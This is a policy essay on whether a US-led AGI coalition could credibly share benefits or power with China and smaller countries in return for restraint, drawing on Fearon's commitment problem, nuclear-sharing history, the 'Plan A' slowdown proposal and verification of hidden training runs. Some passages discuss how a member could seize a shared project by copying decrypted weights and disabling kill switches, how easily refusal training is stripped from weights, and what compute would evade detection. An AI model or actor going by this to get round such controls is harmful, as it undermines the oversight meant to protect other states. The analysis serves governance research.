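Mazarr doubts that the decisive moment will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, while each invests enough to keep up and protects its infrastructure. He says most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

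The value of a share depends a great deal on whether Mazarr or Hendrycks is right. If Mazarr is right, L is small for China and the bargain is mostly commercial, so a larger share would make a real difference. If Hendrycks is right, the size of the share hardly matters, and China will want something that protects China itself.

### Sharing power as well as benefits

Washington might have to share power if it wanted China to give up its most advanced AI work. China would worry that the United States could take the concession, keep complete control of the technology and later stop paying. Money would give China little protection against that, so it might instead ask for advanced chips on its own soil, defensive military technology or a veto over how the project uses its most capable models.

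In the formula, power-sharing reduces what China would lose if the coalition betrayed it. In the second row of the table, racing is worth −60 to the outsider. If power-sharing halves the loss from betrayal to 50, and the loss from losing a race stays at 100, then accepting is worth −50 even if the coalition never delivers any of the promised benefits. The outsider should therefore accept, since −50 is better than −60.

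But chips and know-how would also help China race. If they raised its chance of winning from 30% to 50%, racing would be worth −30, and China would again need at least a one-in-three chance that the coalition would keep its word. Sharing them would then work no better than doubling the original share. The coalition would do best to share what helps China defend itself without helping it build a rival AGI, such as protection against engineered diseases or a vote on deployment, though many useful technologies, including chips, would help with both.

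Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about citizens who have lost their jobs to AI. They suggest giving each person control of some computing power, to use or lease to others, because governments could later withhold the wealth they hand out.

### Plan A and the problem of equal terms

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a deal in which the United States and China share a lot of power. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls the deal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The deal would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group calls for a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries move towards superintelligence slowly and safely.

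Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains its terms. Washington and Beijing would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones, finding an estimated 98.5%. The chips would go into data centres that both countries could inspect. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training models, but both governments would impose the same limit on capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on safety.

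The paper argues that China would accept the plan because it shares American fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. China would also get access to American research, because the plan requires companies to be open about how they train their models.

Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten concedes that this part "isn't strictly necessary", since no other country could do much to disrupt the deal. That might alarm a country relying on the offer, because if the two powers don't need its agreement, it has little leverage to stop them from cutting its share later.

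The plan also shows how benefits can turn into power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. The rivals would have to negotiate the size of this economy, even though it would also supply medicine and consumer goods.

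In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. China would receive algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. If the United States kept a decisive lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Friedman adds that Chinese leaders could understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

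Some readers quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* agree. One thinks China might accept equality in AI but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent. Zvi replies that, if so, there may be no terms both sides would accept, because even a wise American government would want a lot in return for equality. He still thinks a crisis could make a deal possible, just as the pandemic made lockdowns and huge cash payments possible.

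Plan A answers that Washington needs China's agreement to slow down safely, because China may overtake it if it slows American AI alone. Plan A also says that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, and that Washington would become keener if China caught up. But China would then become less keen. The best chance for a deal may come when neither side is confident of winning, or when both fear losing control of AI more than they fear each other.

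They don't claim this is likely. Friedman reports that individual authors give the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years. He would start smaller, with crisis hotlines, joint tests for the most dangerous capabilities and some export-control relief that Washington could reverse.

### What civil nuclear help bought

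Governments have tried trading technology for restraint before. In his Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The United States and other suppliers then provided many countries with research reactors, fuel and training. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive. Its plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that ran with heavy water from the United States.

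The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, made the bargain more explicit. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits parties to facilitating the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Sharing technology gives the recipient more independence than API access would, because a country that has learned to run a reactor keeps that knowledge even if the supplier leaves.

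Few of the countries that signed went on to build nuclear weapons, but it's hard to know how much Article IV contributed to this. Japan and West Germany also had American military protection. None of the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty gave up its weapons in return for reactors. China joined only in 1992, nearly three decades after its first nuclear test, and kept its arsenal. The nuclear bargain is therefore better evidence about what Kenya might accept than about what China might.

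Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager apply the idea to technology races in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the agency that grew out of Eisenhower's speech. In their model, a leader can share knowledge with a laggard in return for restraint in developing the dangerous technology. But knowledge with peaceful uses may also help the laggard race, so the leader has to offer enough to make restraint worthwhile without making a race much easier for the laggard to win.

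Political scientists disagree about how often civil nuclear help has backfired. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), found that countries receiving it were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially when they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He argues that the programmes give countries more technical ability, but also attract foreign scrutiny and make sanctions more costly.

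Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things, since a country can receive nuclear aid without building an energy programme, and both may be partly right. Fuhrmann's result is a reason not to give chips or training know-how to a country that feels threatened, which describes China well. Miller's explanation is a reason to offer help that the coalition can monitor and withdraw, such as API access. But the easier that access is to withdraw, the less it protects the country that depends on it.

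### Competing with free models

Access is also worth less when a country can get good AI elsewhere. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Mazarr notes that Chinese experts see such models as a long-term advantage in winning global influence, even though they are less powerful than the best closed ones.

The coalition's API therefore benefits Kenya only to the extent that the coalition's model is better than the best one Kenya can download, and nobody can switch off a downloaded model. The offer could still be valuable if the coalition had a wide lead in medicine or engineering. If the free models are only a few months behind, Kenya would lose little by refusing, unless refusal also meant the trade ban in Forethought's plan.

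An agreement between Washington and Beijing could change this. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrict the release of models that are very good at virology or hacking, to keep them from terrorists. If China went along, bystanders would lose access to the most capable free models. They would then have more to fear from losing the coalition's API.

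## Whether the promise could be believed and enforced

In return for a promised share, the outsider would stop training frontier models now, but the coalition would pay only later, once AGI is earning money. By then the outsider would have no programme to fall back on, and the coalition might be too strong for anyone to punish for breaking its promise.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot prove now that it won't. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account. Two states divide something valuable every year, and either can go to war if it dislikes the terms. One of them is about to become stronger, and will then demand more, which the other will have to accept. The weakening state expects this, so it may fight while it still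 has a chance, even though both would prefer a lasting compromise.

Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year, and each year's prize counts for 90% as much as the one before, so the whole stream is worth 10. An outsider has a 50% chance of winning a war today and would lose 0.5 by fighting it, so fighting now is worth 4.5. Once the coalition has AGI, the outsider's chance of winning falls to 5% and fighting is worth nothing, so the coalition can keep the whole prize without provoking a war. To prevent a war today, the coalition could hand over all of this year's prize, but that is worth only 1. The other 3.5 would have to come from later transfers, which the coalition would have no reason to make.

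In Fearon's general result, the weakening state does better by attacking when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after it grows stronger, c is the weakening state's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year's prize. In the example, the left side is 0.355 and the right side is 0.005, so the condition is met.

No state in this model is greedy or misinformed. Fearon says the weakening state fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. Russia could have promised in 1914 not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

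An outsider would also weaken itself by keeping its side of the bargain. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. A frontier AI programme is a much bigger source of bargaining power than those islands were.

Powell (2006) writes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that if power shifts far enough and fast enough, the side that gains it "is certain to want to renege" on promised payments. A promised share of an AGI project's benefits is a payment of this kind.

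This logic may not lead governments to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. But an outsider can refuse the offer and keep its programme without attacking anyone.

In principle, a rising state could make its promises believable by giving up some of its future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't limit its own future strength, as states do when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. Fearon also allows that a rising state may gain by transferring some of its new power to its rival. For the coalition, this would mean giving outsiders something it could not later take back.

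### What the coalition could take back

| What the outsider receives | How the coalition could withdraw it | What the outsider would keep | Danger to the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Close the accounts, at once | Whatever it learned from the outputs | Fairly low |
| Dividends | Stop paying, by decree | Money already paid | Low |
| Equity | Seize or cancel the holding | Past dividends | Low, unless it carries votes |
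| Chips on its own soil | Stop repairs and replacements | Several years' use | High |
| Model weights | No way to withdraw them | The model | Very high |

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen points out that a giver needs more credibility when the benefits are easy to revoke. But the benefits that are hardest to revoke are also the most dangerous to give.

Equity would give outsiders less protection than it might seem to. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner. The Chinese government blocked exports from China of Nexperia's chips, which carmakers needed, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. China could defend its investment because it had something to withhold, but Kenya would have nothing similar if the coalition cancelled its shares.

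Cash paid in advance is a partial exception, since it is hard to recover and does little direct harm. But the coalition would have no AGI profits to distribute until it had AGI, and by then the outsider would be losing its bargaining power. Justen also notes that a very large, irrevocable payment begins to look like power-sharing, because the recipient can spend it on anything.

### Safeguards and who could defeat them

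Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine a related promise: that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. In their model, a government that wants to dominate others keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Spending money beforehand to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive government would do the same to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Only a penalty that still hurts after AGI can deter such a government, and AGI may make most penalties seem minor. The people in charge may also change, or want different things once they have more power.

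A ratified treaty would give the promise legal force, but a US president could withdraw from it without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Donald Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

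Justen suggests that China could halt its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if Washington cheated. This would protect China well while it was a few months behind. If the coalition pulled years ahead, which it could do without breaking any rule, a restart would no longer be much of a threat. Fearon's work suggests that gradual exchange succeeds when states can divide power finely enough that no single step changes the balance much. Countries can trade chips in small batches, but they could not divide a sudden leap in AI research in the same way.

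**Escrow.** The United States could deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its word. Patell and Guest see three difficulties:

- If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, the United States can wait until then and cheat the next day.
- A deposit that is large today might be trivial to a country enriched by AGI. They suggest, speculatively, using things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts.
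- The United States might take the deposit back by force.

Their best answer to the first difficulty is to keep American chips permanently in a country that Washington has little control over. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington cheated. To recover them, the United States would have to move against the host and the outsider at the same time. But it would be hard to find a host that Washington trusted to leave the chips alone and Beijing trusted to seize them.

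Inspectors could warn outsiders of a breach in time for them to respond, but could not force the coalition to share its benefits. They would also have to show that the known AI systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Anyone holding a model's weights can easily remove its training to refuse harmful requests, so a model that passed an inspection might behave differently a week later.

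Forethought would put half the project's computing power in founding countries other than the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founding countries, two thirds of which would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

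These measures would make it harder for the United States to take over the project. It might still succeed if it copied the weights while they were decrypted for use and disabled the switches on its own half of the computing power. A takeover would be easier to prevent before AGI than after, when the United States could use the AI to help carry it out.

No outsider holds any of these controls. If the members stopped paying countries in good standing, they would keep another $100 billion of every $1 trillion in profit. Japan or Germany might shut down a data centre to stop an American coup, but would probably not do so to get Kenya its dividend. Giving Beijing a shutdown switch would solve this problem for China, but would also let it halt the project during any dispute.

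An automatic penalty would not depend on a founder's goodwill. Patell and Guest consider systems that would lock or destroy important American assets if the United States launched a first strike, though a false alarm could be disastrous. They cite the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. But that mechanism was aimed at Iran, and the United States faced no comparable penalty when Trump left the deal in 2018.

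But outsiders may not need complete reassurance. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may be unsure whether AI can bring lasting dominance, whether the United States will achieve it, and whether it would abuse that position. In the earlier formula, a country with a 30% chance of winning needed only about a one-in-three chance that the coalition would keep its promise. Several imperfect safeguards might provide that much assurance for a few years. This would be most useful if the coalition used the time to hand over lasting benefits.

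### Catching and punishing a hidden project

The coalition would also have reason to distrust China, which could take the benefits and secretly train a model above Forethought's limit of 10^27 operations.

China would find it hard to hide a training run of 10^27 operations if it did the run quickly. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Finishing in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips and roughly 400 megawatts of power. Spreading the run over a year would reduce that to 80,000 chips and 110 megawatts. A run of 10^26 operations, which can already produce a very capable model, would need only about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and inspectors would have much more trouble telling it apart from ordinary commercial work.

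Chinese companies could also use computing power elsewhere. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. They also cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers thought to contain restricted Nvidia chips. Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these passages.

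Their objection is stronger against rules on how countries use AI than against a limit on training. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without knowing what a model will do. But they would need Beijing's cooperation and could never be sure of finding every site. Plan A's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips assumes that both powers help with the search.

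If inspectors did find a hidden project, the coalition might still hesitate to act. Closing China's API accounts would do coalition companies little harm, but ending all AI-related trade would hurt them as well as China, and China could retaliate. In autumn 2025, Washington extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths. Within weeks, the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year. Beijing would remember that suspension when judging whether the coalition would carry out a threatened embargo.

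A small country would have less protection. The coalition could cut off Kenya's share with little harm to itself, even over a dispute unrelated to AI. The threat of a cutoff is therefore most believable against the countries least likely to have a hidden AGI project.

### What Washington has offered so far

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for exporting American chips, models and software together to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. An executive order issued the same day created a programme to help groups of companies sell these packages abroad. The plan also called for tighter controls to keep technology from reaching adversaries. This strategy aims to win customers and promises other countries no share of the profits.

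The administration had already rescinded its predecessor's rule on which countries could buy advanced chips, two days before companies had to comply. Many countries welcomed the change, but it showed how quickly a new president can rewrite the terms of access to American AI.

Pax Silica comes closer to a coalition with shared interests. The US State Department organised it to secure the supply chains for AI, and fifteen countries signed its declaration between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the former State Department adviser Ryan Fedasiuk in *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026). He describes the members as having a stake in one another's success. Qatar brings capital, Israel brings engineering and the Philippines brings assembly. He warns that Washington will provoke a backlash if it treats its partners as vassals. A poor country with no minerals, money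 or factories to contribute would find it harder to get a stake.

American policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly in 2025. In April Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. By August it had agreed to allow them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25%. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. If Beijing is wary of chips it can hold and inspect, it will probably be warier of access through an API.

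Washington has reasons to be careful with API access too. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

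The accusations complicate the idea of safe, revocable sharing, because the coalition can close an account but cannot recover what a Chinese company's model has already learned from the answers. The coalition would probably respond by monitoring users, limiting what they can ask and withholding its best models. These restrictions would make good standing less valuable to honest outsiders too.

### What Beijing says it wants

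China's leaders object to one country, or one group of allies, controlling AI. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, delivered in July 2026, Xi (2026) asked how everyone could benefit from AI while the divide between countries kept widening. In the Chinese text, he says AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not a solo by one country. He calls AI the common wealth of humanity and urges countries to oppose anyone who puts their own security above that of others.

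An American-led monopoly would conflict with nearly all of this, even if it paid dividends, but a shared project with real Chinese influence might not. The speech gives no terms on which China would limit its own models, so it is poor evidence of what Beijing would accept in a negotiation.

China has also built its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The agreement commits WAICO to "joint contribution for shared benefit", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and it sits outside the United Nations system, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

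At the same conference, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres for regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The offer is modest, since 1,000 training places a year will not go far across the developing world. But Xi did not ask the recipients to give up AI programmes in return, and China cannot take back training that people have already received. A third country may find this offer easier to believe than a promised share of the benefits from an AGI that does not yet exist.

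Dodge and Hochberg see WAICO as a way for Beijing to set the rules and slow down the leader. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it expects American law to hold Americans to an agreement while the Communist Party lets Chinese companies ignore it. They say China has treated trade agreements this way, taking the benefits and using its power to block enforcement. This complaint is more relevant than their arms control examples, Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union, because it is about China and because good standing would also offer market access in return for compliance.

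Beijing has its own complaints. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke pointed out in The Wire China in 2025 that the international network of AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that Washington had put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. They found no sign at the time of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and saw strong interest in China in cooperating on AI risks. China was also a party to the Iran deal that Trump abandoned. Chinese negotiators could accept Dodge and Hochberg's account of how strong states treat agreements and apply it to the United States.

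China's export policy now resembles what a cautious coalition would do. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas but still let foreigners use Chinese AI through websites, apps and APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. If Beijing later keeps the weights of its best models at home, Kenya will have to choose between the coalition's API and China's, and either supplier will be able to cut off its access.
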